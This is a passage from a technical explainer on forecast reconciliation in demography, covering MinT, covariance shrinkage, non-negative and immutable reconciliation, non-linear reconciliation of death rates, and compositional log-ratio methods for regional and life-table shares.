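A forecasting method is unbiased if its errors average zero. When the base forecasts are unbiased and $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{I}$, the reconciled forecasts are unbiased too. Hyndman and colleagues show that a top-down method that uses only the total and fixed shares can never satisfy $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{I}$. For example, if the expected populations of A and B are 1,811.4 and 1,000 thousand, a perfect national forecast divided equally gives each 1,405.7 thousand. A method that fixes the total but adjusts separate local forecasts, as in the third row of the table, does satisfy the equation.

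The assumption that base forecasts are unbiased does not fit the compound growth example well. If A and B keep growing at their own rates, the gap is a predictable bias in the national projection, and sharing it out lowers two correct regional forecasts. Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend correcting bias in the base forecasts before reconciling them. Here, raising the national growth rate every year, as described earlier, would close the gap entirely. In practice, some of the gap usually comes from different data and judgements, and combination suits that part better.

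Another option is to drop the condition $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{I}$ and choose the **G** that gives the smallest average error, whether or not the forecasts are biased. Wickramasuriya proves that this does at least as well as MinT, on average, for every series if the forecaster knows the true statistical relationships. The advantage can disappear when those relationships are estimated. In a simulation with 43 series, 100 past observations of each and positively related errors, the unconstrained method raised the total squared error by 9% compared with the base forecasts, while MinT reduced it by between 15% and 17%.

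### Estimating the error matrix

Forecasters have to estimate the **W** in the formula. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list five common choices in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*. The table applies them to the two regions, using the variances above and an invented covariance of 2,000 between the errors of A and B (a correlation of 0.63).

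| Choice of **W** | Assumption about errors | Nation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Equal variances, no correlation | 2,734.3 | 1,772.8 | 961.4 |
| Structural | Variance proportional to the number of detailed series in the total | 2,753.5 | 1,782.4 | 971.1 |
| Diagonal | Each series has its own variance, no correlation | 2,731.6 | 1,747.5 | 984.0 |
| Full sample covariance | Past variances and correlations taken at face value | 2,722.4 | 1,749.1 | 973.3 |
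| Shrunken covariance | Past correlations reduced, here by 60% | 2,727.2 | 1,748.3 | 979.0 |

Correlation between the regions' errors makes their sum less reliable, so the nation moves less when the matrix includes it.

Equal weights are easy to use but work badly when populations differ greatly in size. With one level of areas below the national total, they change every series by the same number of people. Suppose a country of 60 million people has 300 districts, which makes 301 series with the national total. If the district projections summed to 602,000 more than the national projection, about 1% of the population, every district would lose 2,000 people. That would barely change a large city's projection, but an island district with 2,000 residents would have none left. Hyndman and colleagues justify equal weights by assuming that the error in each total is roughly the sum of the errors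 in its parts. That is reasonable when the base forecasts nearly add up, but less so when different teams produce them.

The diagonal choice needs one variance for each series. The full covariance matrix also needs a covariance for each pair of series, which makes 14,196 variances and covariances for a structure with 168 series, like the Japanese one that Shang and Hyndman used. Thirty years of annual errors provide only 5,040 numbers to estimate them from. The estimated matrix would contain at most 30 independent patterns, too few to satisfy the 74 adding-up equations, so neither formula would have a solution. Even with somewhat more data, the estimate would contain many correlations that arose by chance.

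Shrinkage is the usual remedy. The forecaster takes a weighted average of the sample covariance matrix and a diagonal matrix of the sample variances:

$$
\widehat{\mathbf{W}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(\widehat{\mathbf{W}}_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\mathbf{W}}_1.
$$

$\widehat{\mathbf{W}}_1$ is the sample covariance matrix of the one-year-ahead forecast errors, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.6$, each variance stays the same and each covariance falls by 60%, so the 2,000 in the example becomes 800. The resulting matrix has an inverse as long as every variance is positive and $\lambda$ is above zero.

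In Wickramasuriya's simulation with 43 series, shrinkage fitted past data slightly worse than the full sample covariance but forecast slightly better. Shrinkage reduced total squared error by 17%, compared with 15% for the sample covariance, 14% for separate variances and 4% for equal weights. However, each series had 100 past observations, which is more than most regions have in annual data. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024) adapts the method to shorter series. Li and colleagues shrink the covariance towards a matrix in which a few common factors drive all the errors, which may suit areas that share national swings in births or migration.

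According to *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025), there is no standard way to estimate **W** more than one step ahead. The 2019 paper assumes that the errors become larger further ahead but keep the same pattern, so the factor by which they grow cancels out of the formula.

This assumption is convenient but doubtful for a population 30 years ahead. If migration trends make A's errors grow tenfold and B's only fivefold, weights based on one-year-ahead errors give A too much weight. Measuring long-range errors directly is little better, because 40 years of data contain at most ten 30-year errors, which overlap for most of their length. A forecaster without a usable record must choose the variances by judgement, and that choice can matter as much as the method.

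### What the accuracy guarantee covers

Reconciliation comes with a mathematical guarantee. If **y** is the outcome, then

$$
(\mathbf{y}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}})'\mathbf{W}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}}) \;\le\; (\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})'\mathbf{W}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}).
$$

The left side is the squared error of the reconciled forecasts, summed over the whole set and weighted by $\mathbf{W}^{-1}$, and the right side is the same measure for the base forecasts. By Pythagoras' theorem, the left side can never exceed the right, whatever the outcome and whichever **W** the forecaster uses. The outcome lies on the plane of coherent points, and the reconciled forecast is the foot of the perpendicular from the base forecast to that plane. The three points therefore form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs from the base forecast to the outcome.

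The guarantee does not apply to individual series. Suppose A and B turn out exactly as their planners projected. With equal weights, reconciliation reduces the national error from 115.7 to 77.1 thousand people but introduces an error of 38.6 thousand in each region. The sum of squared errors falls by a third. Bottom-up forecasts would have been exactly right, but the guarantee still holds because it only compares reconciled forecasts with the base forecasts.

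The measure must also use the same weights as the reconciliation. Wickramasuriya points out that the ordinary, unweighted sum of squared errors is guaranteed not to rise only when the weights are equal. Suppose A grows to 1,900 thousand and B stays at 1,000 thousand. With the variances of 3,600, 6,400 and 1,600, reconciliation lowers the weighted error from 12.8 to 11.7. But the unweighted sum rises from about 49,600 to 51,900, because reconciliation moves A's forecast further from the outcome.

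Wickramasuriya proves that if the base forecasts are unbiased and **W** is correct, MinT does not increase the expected squared error of any series. The table gives the expected squared errors for the two regions when the true variances are 3,600, 6,400 and 1,600.

| Series | Base | Bottom-up | Equal weights | MinT | Nation fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 3,600 | 8,000 | 2,489 | 2,483 | 3,600 |
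| A | 6,400 | 6,400 | 3,422 | 2,869 | 3,584 |
| B | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,822 | 1,379 | 1,424 |
| Sum | 11,600 | 16,000 | 7,733 | 6,731 | 8,608 |

Equal weights produce most of the gain for the nation and for A, but they make B's forecast worse because they adjust it too much to fit the two less reliable forecasts. The forecaster never knows the true **W**, so any series can end up with a worse forecast on average, as B does here.

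The guarantee depends on the constraints being linear, as sums are. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* shows that it does not generally hold for quantities such as death rates, because their coherent points form a curved surface.

### Negative populations

Reconciliation can turn a positive forecast negative. Suppose the forecasts for some future year are 20 men over 100 for a country, but 30 and 2 for its two regions. With equal weights, the country's figure rises by 4 and each region's falls by 4, which gives 24 for the country, 26 for the first region and −2 for the second.

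Replacing −2 with zero breaks the sum again. Non-negative least squares finds the closest coherent forecasts in which no detailed figure is below zero, which here are 25, 25 and 0. Projecting onto this smaller set keeps the accuracy guarantee because real populations are never negative, so the outcome is always in the set. Forecasters can also fix each negative figure at zero and reconcile the rest again, which gives the same answer in this example but not always in larger structures.

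Girolimetto compares these procedures with quicker ones that set negative detailed figures to zero and then restore the sums. One version adds the parts again, which gives a total of 26 and parts of 26 and 0. Another keeps the reconciled total and subtracts the excess from the positive parts, which gives a total of 24 and parts of 24 and 0. If there are several positive parts, forecasters can share the excess in proportion to each part's size, squared size or error variance.

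In a test on 525 monthly series of Australian tourism, every reconciliation method produced some negative forecasts, even though all the base forecasts were positive. Quick repairs to the negative values were about as accurate as exact optimisation and took almost no extra time. Net migration can be negative, so a forecaster should leave off the non-negativity constraint or reconcile arrivals and departures separately.

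### Keeping a published national figure

A statistical office may be unable to change its national projection because ministries already use it. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022) describes a method that keeps chosen forecasts unchanged and adjusts the rest by least squares. The fixed forecasts can come from different levels. The method also handles grouped structures, keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased and can prevent negative results. An office could, for example, fix the national total and the projection for a city based on a recent census, then adjust every other area so that the projections add up.

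The fixed forecasts must be consistent with one another. In the example of North and South, planners could keep the total of 10.60 million and the forecast of 5.40 million women, which would leave 5.20 million men. They could not also keep the forecast of 5.25 million men. For the same reason, they could not fix the total and both regional forecasts.

Fixing the national total reduces accuracy if the local forecasts contain useful information about the nation. In the table of expected errors, the sum is 8,608 with the nation fixed and 6,731 with MinT. The guarantee also no longer holds for the regions. If A and B turn out exactly as projected, forcing them to fit the national figure creates errors of 92.5 and 23.1 thousand and leaves the national error unchanged. This is a simpler case of the GLA's complaint about scaling. An office that must keep its total can still improve on a single scaling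 factor by adjusting the less reliable local projections more.

### Bad forecasts and software

Least squares penalises large changes heavily, so one bad forecast affects every other figure. Suppose someone types 5.20 million instead of 4.20 million for North in the nine-series example. With equal weights, the reconciled figure for North rises from 4.18 to 4.63 million, South falls from 6.45 to 6.22 million, and the total rises from 10.63 to 10.85 million.

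Wang and colleagues replace the squares with measures that penalise large changes less, such as the absolute size of each change. Almost all of the correction would then fall on North's mistyped figure. In their simulations, minimising absolute changes with equal weights did well for medium- and long-range forecasts, sometimes better than any alternative. This would help forecasters who cannot estimate **W** far ahead, although the tests did not use population data. An unusual local forecast may be correct, for example where a new town is being built, so a planner should check why it is unusual before letting the method override it.

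Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026) compare R and Python software in *Forecast Reconciliation in R* and find that only their own packages, FoReco and its Python counterpart FoRecoPy, can both rule out negative results and keep chosen forecasts fixed. Several other packages, including hts and fabletools, provide MinT itself. Computing time is rarely an obstacle, since the summing matrix is mostly zeros, which software can skip. Wickramasuriya reports an earlier simulation that reconciled nearly 5.5 million series in under ten minutes.

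## How are birth and death rates reconciled, when rates do not add?

Suppose a country has two areas. Area A has 100,000 people and a death rate of 0.010, or 10 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and area B has 300,000 people and a death rate of 0.006. A has 1,000 deaths a year and B has 1,800, so the country has 2,800 deaths among 400,000 people, a rate of 0.007. That is neither the sum of the local rates (0.016) nor their simple average (0.008). If 50,000 people then move from B to A and take on A's death rate, each area has 1,500 deaths a year and the national rate rises to 0.0075, although neither local rate has changed.

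The national rate is the average of the local rates, weighted by exposure:

$$
R = \frac{E_A}{E}\,R_A + \frac{E_B}{E}\,R_B .
$$

The weights were 0.25 and 0.75 before the move and 0.375 and 0.625 after it. Two teams could therefore agree on every local death rate but disagree on the national one if they expect different numbers of people in each area.

Birth rates work the same way, with births in place of deaths and women of each age as the exposure. The weights differ by age, which matters for the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through every age at current rates. Suppose women in A average 0.05 births a year in their twenties and 0.15 in their thirties, while women in B average 0.15 and then 0.05. Both areas have a total fertility rate of 2.0. But if A has 20% of the country's women in their twenties and 80% of those in their thirties, the national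 birth rate is 0.13 at both ages and the national total fertility rate is 2.6. A weighted average of 2.0 and 2.0 is always 2.0, so forecasters have to reconcile birth rates age by age.

### A summing matrix of exposure shares

For rates, Shang and Hyndman replace the 1s in the summing matrix with exposure shares. After the move, the matrix for A and B is

$$
\begin{bmatrix} R \\ R_A \\ R_B \end{bmatrix}
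=
\begin{bmatrix} 0.375 & 0.625 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} R_A \\ R_B \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The formula for optimal combination then works as before. Suppose the base forecasts are 0.0080 for the nation, 0.0100 for A and 0.0060 for B. The local forecasts imply a national rate of 0.0075, which is 0.0005 below the national forecast. With equal weights, reconciliation lowers the national rate to 0.00767 and raises A to 0.01012 and B to 0.00620. B changes more than A because it has more people and so more influence on the national rate. *Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* (Shang, 2016) applied bottom-up and optimal combination methods to infant death rates in Australia and its regions.

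The shares change every year, so the forecaster has to predict the matrix as well as the rates. Japan's 47 prefectures, eight regions and two sexes require 470 shares at each age. Shang and Hyndman forecast each share with its own ARIMA model, a standard model that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. They describe no step that makes the shares in each row sum to one. If the forecast shares for three areas were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.27, they would sum to 1.02. If all three areas had a death rate of 0.00700, the national rate would then come out at 0.00714, higher than in any of them. Dividing each row by its sum would solve this.

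A demographer who runs a full cohort-component projection can calculate the shares from the projected populations instead. The calculation has to go one year at a time, because reconciling this year's death rates changes the number of survivors and therefore next year's shares.

*Grouped multivariate and functional time series forecasting* (Shang and Haberman, 2017) uses a shortcut for ages 60 and over. It forecasts the exposure at age 60 and assumes that next year's number of 61-year-olds will equal this year's number of 60-year-olds, and so on up the ages. Ten years ahead, everyone aged 70 or over is already in the data. But the shortcut ignores deaths, which matters when one group dies faster than another. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women aged 80, and 6% of the men and 4% of the women die each year. Ten years later, women are 55% of the survivors, but under the shortcut they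 are still 50%.

To measure the error that forecasting the exposure shares adds, Shang and Haberman repeated their bottom-up forecasts for Japan with the exposures that actually occurred. Surprisingly, the typical error in the national forecasts rose from 0.44 deaths per 100 people with the forecast shares to 0.63 with the actual shares. Forecasting the national rates directly gave 0.65. With the actual shares, all of the error comes from the local rates, so the mistakes in the forecast shares must have partly cancelled the mistakes in the rates. That was luck, and in another country the two sets of mistakes could reinforce each other.

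### Models that work on logarithms

The Lee–Carter model and those used by Shang and Hyndman forecast the logarithms of death rates, which keeps every rate positive and handles the wide range of rates between childhood and old age. But the adding-up requirement applies to the rates themselves. Averaging the logarithms of 0.010 and 0.006 with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 gives a rate of 0.0068, whereas averaging the rates gives 0.0070. Forecasters therefore convert the logarithms back into rates before reconciliation.

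Converting a forecast of a rate's logarithm back to a rate introduces a bias. If the forecast of the logarithm is right on average with a typical error of 0.2, and the errors follow a bell curve, the actual rate will average about 2% above the converted rate. Forecasters should correct for this before reconciling the rates.

Reconciling converted rates can also undo the protection against negative values. Suppose the forecasts for ten-year-olds are 5 deaths per 100,000 for the nation, 20 for A and 1 for B, with the same shares as before. Reconciling them with equal weights would give B a rate of −0.3 per 100,000.

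### Reconciling the counts and then dividing

Deaths and exposures do add up, so a forecaster can reconcile each with an ordinary summing matrix and then divide deaths by exposures to get rates. Li (2020), in *Examining the Oldest-Old Mortality in the U.S.*, did this for Americans aged 80 and over. The 50 states and the District of Columbia, two sexes and 21 age groups make 2,142 detailed series of deaths. Li forecast these and their totals with ARIMA models, reconciled the forecasts with MinT, did the same for exposures and then calculated the rates. The resulting deaths and exposures add up at every level, and every rate equals deaths divided by exposure. Li objects that Shang and Haberman's approach ignores the hierarchy within the exposures, so it makes no use of separate population forecasts for states and the nation.

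Li's approach does not directly forecast the death rate, which is often steadier than deaths or exposures. When a large birth cohort turns 80, deaths at that age jump even if the risk of dying has not changed, and a model fitted only to past deaths may treat the jump as a trend. An earlier version, presented in *Assessing longevity inequality in the U.S.* (2019), instead obtained the base forecasts of deaths by multiplying forecast exposures by Lee–Carter death rates. That version uses a rate model but no direct forecast of deaths, so each version omits one of the three possible forecasts.

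### Adjusting deaths, exposures and rates together

The method in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* starts from separate forecasts of deaths, exposures and rates, and adjusts them together by the smallest amount that makes every sum and ratio hold. Taking logarithms would turn each ratio into a subtraction but would not make the problem linear, because the logarithm of total deaths is not the sum of the logarithms of local deaths.

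If $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ holds all the base forecasts, the problem is

$$
\min_{\mathbf{z}}\;(\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})'\,\mathbf{W}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})
\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{g}(\mathbf{z})=\mathbf{0}.
$$

The quantity to minimise is the same weighted distance as in optimal combination. The function **g** lists the constraints, each written so that it equals zero when it holds. For one area with *D* deaths, *E* people and a death rate of *R*, the constraint is $D - RE = 0$. The solution satisfies

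$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \hat{\mathbf{y}} + \mathbf{W}\,\tilde{\mathbf{J}}\,\boldsymbol{\lambda},
$$

where each column of $\tilde{\mathbf{J}}$ is the gradient of one constraint and $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ (the Lagrange multipliers) says how far to move along each. With sums alone, the gradients are constant and a single formula gives the answer. Here they depend on the solution itself, so the computer has to approach it in steps.

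Suppose the forecasts for one area are 1,560 deaths, 150,000 people and a rate of 10 deaths per 1,000 people. The population and rate imply 1,500 deaths, 60 fewer than forecast. The computer reconciles the forecasts in steps. At each step, it replaces the curved surface of coherent points with a flat one that touches it at the latest estimate, then projects the base forecasts onto the flat surface.

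| | Base forecast | Typical error | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,560.0 | 60 | 1,533.33 | 1,533.49 |
| People | 150,000 | 3,000 | 150,667 | 150,674 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 10.000 | 0.4 | 10.178 | 10.178 |
| People × rate | 1,500.0 | | 1,533.45 | 1,533.49 |

One step cuts the gap from 60 deaths to about a tenth of a death, and the next removes almost all the rest. The researchers' R package, nlcReco, uses sequential quadratic programming, a more general version of this procedure that can also prevent negative results. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) solve the same problem with Newton's method in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*.

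The weights matter even more here than with sums, because the series have different units. Equal weights penalize a change of 0.0004 in the rate far less than a change of 60 deaths. In the example, reconciliation would then keep 1,560 deaths and 150,000 people and raise the rate to 10.4 per 1,000, ignoring the rate forecast. If the forecaster measured the rate per 100,000 people instead, equal weights would give 1,541.5 deaths and a rate of 10.28 per 1,000. Dividing each squared change by its error variance, as in the table, removes this dependence on units.

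### What replaces the accuracy guarantee

For sums, reconciled forecasts are never further from the outcome than the base forecasts, because the coherent points form a flat surface. Reconciliation can move a forecast further from the outcome if the surface is curved, because the outcome can lie on a part that bends back towards the base forecast.

Suppose two quantities, *x* and *y*, must satisfy *y* = *x*². The coherent points form a bowl-shaped curve. A base forecast of (0.1, 1) lies inside the bowl, and the nearest coherent point is about (0.75, 0.57), on the right side. If the outcome is (−0.7, 0.49), on the left side, reconciliation raises the error from 0.95 to 1.45. A base forecast of (0, 1) would have two nearest points, one on each side.

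Reconciliation helps whenever the outcome is closer to the reconciled forecast than to the base forecast. The non-linear reconciliation paper shows that this is guaranteed on part of the curve, for any outcome inside a ball around the reconciled forecast. The ball's radius is the distance from the reconciled forecast to the nearest coherent point that is equally far from both forecasts, which is about 1.01 in the example. The ball is larger when the surface is flatter and, other things being equal, when the base forecast is further from the surface. The forecaster cannot know in advance whether the outcome will fall inside it.

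For some base forecasts, reconciliation is guaranteed to reduce the error whatever the outcome. A base forecast of (1, 0) has this guarantee because it lies outside the bowl, so the curve bends away from it on both sides. The paper and Nespoli and colleagues both prove the guarantee for surfaces that curve in one direction, and for several such constraints at once if the base forecast lies on the outer side of all of them.

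The result is of limited use for two reasons. First, accurate forecasts tend to fall on the wrong side of the surface. If *x* varies, the average of *x*² is larger than the square of the average of *x* (Jensen's inequality again), so the best separate forecasts of *x* and *y* lie inside the bowl. Second, the theorem misses most improvements. When Nespoli and colleagues tested it on simulated data, every improvement it predicted occurred, but many others occurred that it had not predicted. On a bowl-shaped surface with little noise, reconciliation reduced the error in 34% of cases and the theorem identified 10%. On an exponential surface, the figures were 87% and 46%.

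Death rates do not meet the theorem's condition. The surface on which deaths equal people times rate is saddle-shaped, curving up in one direction and down in another, so reconciliation is not guaranteed to improve forecasts on either side of it. The non-linear reconciliation paper still reports that, in simulations with a ratio, the share of reconciled forecasts closer to the truth than the base forecasts was usually above 85%. The lowest share was just above 79%, when the base forecasts were nearly coherent but biased in a direction where the surface curves sharply.

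With ratios, reconciliation can also bias base forecasts that were unbiased. Suppose an area has an even chance of two futures, one with 160,000 people and a death rate of 0.009, and the other with 140,000 people and a rate of 0.011. Deaths are 1,440 in the first and 1,540 in the second. The averages are 150,000 people, a rate of 0.010 and 1,490 deaths, but 150,000 times 0.010 is 1,500. Unbiased forecasts of all three are therefore incoherent, and reconciliation has to move at least one of them away from its correct value.

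Nespoli and colleagues offer a test for surfaces of any shape. The forecaster simulates many possible outcomes, moves each to the surface, and counts how many are closer to the reconciled forecast than to the base forecast. That proportion estimates the chance that reconciliation will help. In most of their tests, the best policy was to reconcile only when the chance was above 50% or 60%. The estimate depends on the quality of the simulated outcomes, and it became less reliable as the data became noisier. A statistical office that must publish coherent figures cannot skip reconciliation, but it could use the test to find the areas where the adjustment is most likely to make the forecast worse.

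### The test on US census divisions

The non-linear reconciliation paper tests the method on male deaths in the United States from 1969 to 2019, leaving out the Covid-19 pandemic. It uses data for the country and its nine census divisions, such as New England and the Pacific. Each of the ten areas has a series for deaths, one for exposure and one for the death rate, which makes 30 series. Deaths and exposures in the divisions must each sum to the national figure, and the death rate in each of the ten areas must equal its deaths divided by its exposure.

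The researchers forecast the rates with Lee–Carter models and the deaths and exposures with ARIMA models. They first fitted the models to data for 1969 to 1996 and forecast up to ten years ahead, then added a year of data and repeated this until the data ran out. This produced 22 sets of forecasts for one year ahead, falling to 13 for ten years ahead.

They compared five ways of making the forecasts coherent:

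- Bottom-up adds the forecast deaths and exposures for the nine divisions, then divides to get the rates.
- The linear rate method, from Li and Hyndman (2021), in *Assessing mortality inequality in the US*, applies MinT to the rates alone, with a modified summing matrix. It does not reconcile deaths or exposures.
- The other three use non-linear reconciliation with equal weights, a separate variance for each series, or a shrunken covariance matrix.

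The table shows each method's error divided by the error of the base forecasts, so a figure below one is an improvement. Errors are root mean squared errors, pooled over all years up to the one shown and averaged across series.

| Years ahead | Method | National rate | Division rates | National deaths and exposures | Division deaths and exposures | All 30 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom-up | 0.408 | 0.510 | 1.033 | 1.000 | 0.795 |
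| 1 | Linear, rates only | 1.015 | 0.997 | – | – | – |
| 1 | Non-linear, equal weights | 0.375 | 0.491 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.777 |
| 1 | Non-linear, separate variances | 0.374 | 0.490 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.776 |
| 1 | Non-linear, shrunken covariance | 0.375 | 0.490 | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.776 |
| Up to 5 | Bottom-up | 0.747 | 0.806 | 1.033 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| Up to 5 | Linear, rates only | 1.015 | 0.997 | – | – | – |
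| Up to 5 | Non-linear, equal weights | 0.695 | 0.769 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.903 |
| Up to 5 | Non-linear, separate variances | 0.694 | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.897 |
| Up to 5 | Non-linear, shrunken covariance | 0.688 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.892 |
| Up to 10 | Bottom-up | 0.956 | 1.008 | 1.033 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Up to 10 | Linear, rates only | 1.014 | 0.997 | – | – | – |
| Up to 10 | Non-linear, equal weights | 0.892 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.976 |
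| Up to 10 | Non-linear, separate variances | 0.892 | 0.943 | 1.004 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| Up to 10 | Non-linear, shrunken covariance | 0.885 | 0.927 | 1.008 | 0.979 | 0.962 |

Bottom-up halves the error of Lee–Carter for death rates one year ahead. A likely reason is that Lee–Carter describes all ages with a single index, so its forecast starts from a smoothed rate that can differ from the latest observed one, while the ARIMA models start from the latest counts. A poor starting point matters less as other errors build up. Over ten years, bottom-up is no better than Lee–Carter for the rates, and slightly worse for the divisions. It is consistently 3% worse than a direct forecast for national deaths and exposures. Its score for division deaths and exposures is exactly one because it leaves those forecasts unchanged.

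Non-linear reconciliation is more accurate than bottom-up in every column at every horizon. With the shrunken covariance matrix, its errors for the ten death rates are smaller than bottom-up's by 4% one year ahead and by 8% over ten years. In statistical tests, this version also outperformed the base forecasts for nearly all ages and divisions.

Most of the short-term gain comes from using a different forecast of the rates, since simply dividing the ARIMA forecasts achieves nearly all of it. The linear rate method reconciles Lee–Carter forecasts only with one another, without the ARIMA forecasts, and their errors barely change. A better model for the rates would probably shrink the advantage of both non-linear reconciliation and bottom-up over the base forecasts.

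The gains are also much smaller for the counts that a population projection needs. Over ten years, forecasts of division deaths and exposures improve by about 2%, and the national forecasts get slightly worse. Census divisions each contain millions of people, so the results may not hold for districts with a handful of deaths at each age.

### Other rates, and whole distributions

The best choice of weights varies with the data. The same paper tests monthly unemployment rates in Australia, which are also ratios of counts that add up. Over two years, equal weights raised the average error by 9% and the shrunken covariance matrix raised it by 1%, while separate variances lowered it by 2%.

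Biswas, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, extend the method from single forecasts to a full range of possible outcomes. They simulate 1,000 values of every series and move each simulated set to the nearest coherent point. They tested this on one-year-ahead forecasts of immigration and citizenship grants per foreign resident in Switzerland's 26 cantons. Equal weights raised the error by 21% for immigration and 36% for citizenship, because the cantons differ widely in size. Using the full covariance matrix lowered it by 7% and 3%. A faster approximation, which adjusts the whole distribution at once, lowered it by 9% and 4%.

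Biswas and colleagues point out that every simulated future can be coherent while the average of those futures is not, as with the two futures for one area above. This is a problem for anyone who has to publish a single figure. If an office published the average population and the average death rate and calculated deaths from them, its figure for deaths would differ from the average number of deaths in its simulations.

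## How do compositional methods make shares add up by construction?

Compositional methods forecast how a total divides among its parts and take the total from another forecast. The forecaster turns the shares into numbers that can take any value, forecasts those numbers, and turns the results back into positive shares that sum to one.

### Why separate forecasts of shares fail

City, Coast and Hills, the three regions in the multiregional example, have 50%, 30% and 20% of their country's people. Suppose City's share has been growing by 2% a year, Coast's has been steady and Hills' has been shrinking by 5% a year. If these trends continue, the shares still sum to 100% after the first year, because City gains one percentage point and Hills loses one. After 20 years, City would have 74.3%, Coast 30.0% and Hills 7.2%, which sum to 111.5%.

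If the forecaster predicts two shares and gives the third region the remainder, the result depends on which region is third. If it is Hills, its share is −4.3%. If it is City, its share is 62.8% instead of 74.3%. Straight-line trends in the shares sum to 100% when every region uses the same years, but individual shares can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, as in the shift-share method.

All these attempts treat the shares as if each could vary freely, when one region's share can rise only if another's falls. In 1982, the statistician John Aitchison proposed solving this by analysing the ratios between the shares.

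### The centred log-ratio

The centred log-ratio of a share is the logarithm of the share divided by the geometric mean of all the shares. For $D$ shares $x_1, \dots, x_D$,

$$
\mathrm{clr}(x_i) = \ln\frac{x_i}{g}, \qquad g = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_D)^{1/D}.
$$

The geometric mean of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.311, so City's log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.311), or 0.476. The table shows the shares forecast for ten years ahead, assuming past trends imply changes of +0.1, 0 and −0.1 in the log-ratios.

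| Step | City | Coast | Hills | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share today | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Centred log-ratio | 0.476 | −0.035 | −0.441 | 0 |
| Forecast change | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Forecast log-ratio | 0.576 | −0.035 | −0.541 | 0 |
| Exponential | 1.778 | 0.965 | 0.582 | 3.326 |
| Forecast share | 0.535 | 0.290 | 0.175 | 1 |

The last step divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so the shares sum to one. The shares are also positive, because exponentials are always positive. Both results hold whatever changes the forecaster puts in the third row.

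Coast's share falls from 30% to 29% even though its log-ratio stays the same, because the log-ratio measures Coast against the geometric mean of the three shares, which falls from 0.311 to 0.301. Ratios between regions are easier to interpret. City starts with 2.5 times as many people as Hills, and the forecast multiplies that ratio by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, to give 3.05.

### Regional shares of a national population

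To apply the method to regions, a demographer converts the shares from each past year or census into log-ratios, extends the trend in each log-ratio, converts the results back to shares and multiplies those by the national projection. If the national projection for ten years' time is 2.2 million, the regional projections are 1,176,000 for City, 639,000 for Coast and 385,000 for Hills.

With two regions and steady trends, the compositional method is the same as the logistic method described earlier. Both give region A, from the compound growth example, 64.4% of the population after 30 years. With more than two regions, the logistic method needs a separate correction and the compositional method does not. The same conversion would make Statistics Iceland's municipal proportions sum to exactly one.

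When the trends are steady, the method also gives the same result as projecting each region at a constant growth rate and scaling to the national total. The shortcut for the table does this by multiplying 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by $e^{0.1}$, 1 and $e^{-0.1}$ and dividing by the sum, which gives the same three shares. As with scaling, regional trends have no effect on the national total. The method also leaves out births, deaths and migration, so a planner cannot trace a change in City's share to any of them.

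### Deaths in a life table

In demography, compositional methods have mostly been used with life tables. A life table follows 100,000 imaginary newborns who experience the death rates of a single year throughout their lives. All of them eventually die, so the deaths sum to 100,000 however healthy the population is. Falling mortality moves the deaths to older ages. The number of real deaths is not fixed and depends on the size of each generation.

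The forecaster can also split the deaths at each age by cause. Suppose 90,000 of the newborns reach age 70 and 20% of them, or 18,000, die before 80. If cancer causes 40% of actual deaths at those ages, it accounts for 7,200 deaths in the table. This split requires no population figures because, as *Analyzing Cause-Specific Mortality Trends using Compositional Functional Data Analysis* (2020) points out, a cause's share of deaths at a given age equals its share of the death rate.

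Oeppen forecast these life-table deaths in 2008 by giving the Lee–Carter model a compositional form. The method has six steps:

1. Arrange the deaths in a table with a row for each year and a column for each combination of age and cause. Divide by 100,000 so that every row sums to one.
2. Divide each share by the geometric mean of its column, then rescale each row to sum to one. This removes the average pattern of deaths, as subtracting the average logarithm does in the Lee–Carter model.
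3. Take the centred log-ratio of each row.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition, which approximates the whole table by one or more yearly indices, each multiplied by a fixed pattern across ages and causes.
5. Forecast each index with a time-series model.
6. Multiply the forecast index by its pattern, take exponentials, multiply by the geometric means from step 2 and rescale to one.

The next table works through step 6 with two causes, two age groups and invented figures per 1,000 newborns. The index is zero in an average year, and its forecast value is 1.

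| | Cancer, under 75 | Cancer, 75+ | Heart disease, under 75 | Heart disease, 75+ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year | 150 | 150 | 250 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Pattern | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Average × exponential | 135.7 | 223.8 | 137.2 | 607.4 | 1,104.1 |
| Forecast | 123 | 203 | 124 | 550 | 1,000 |

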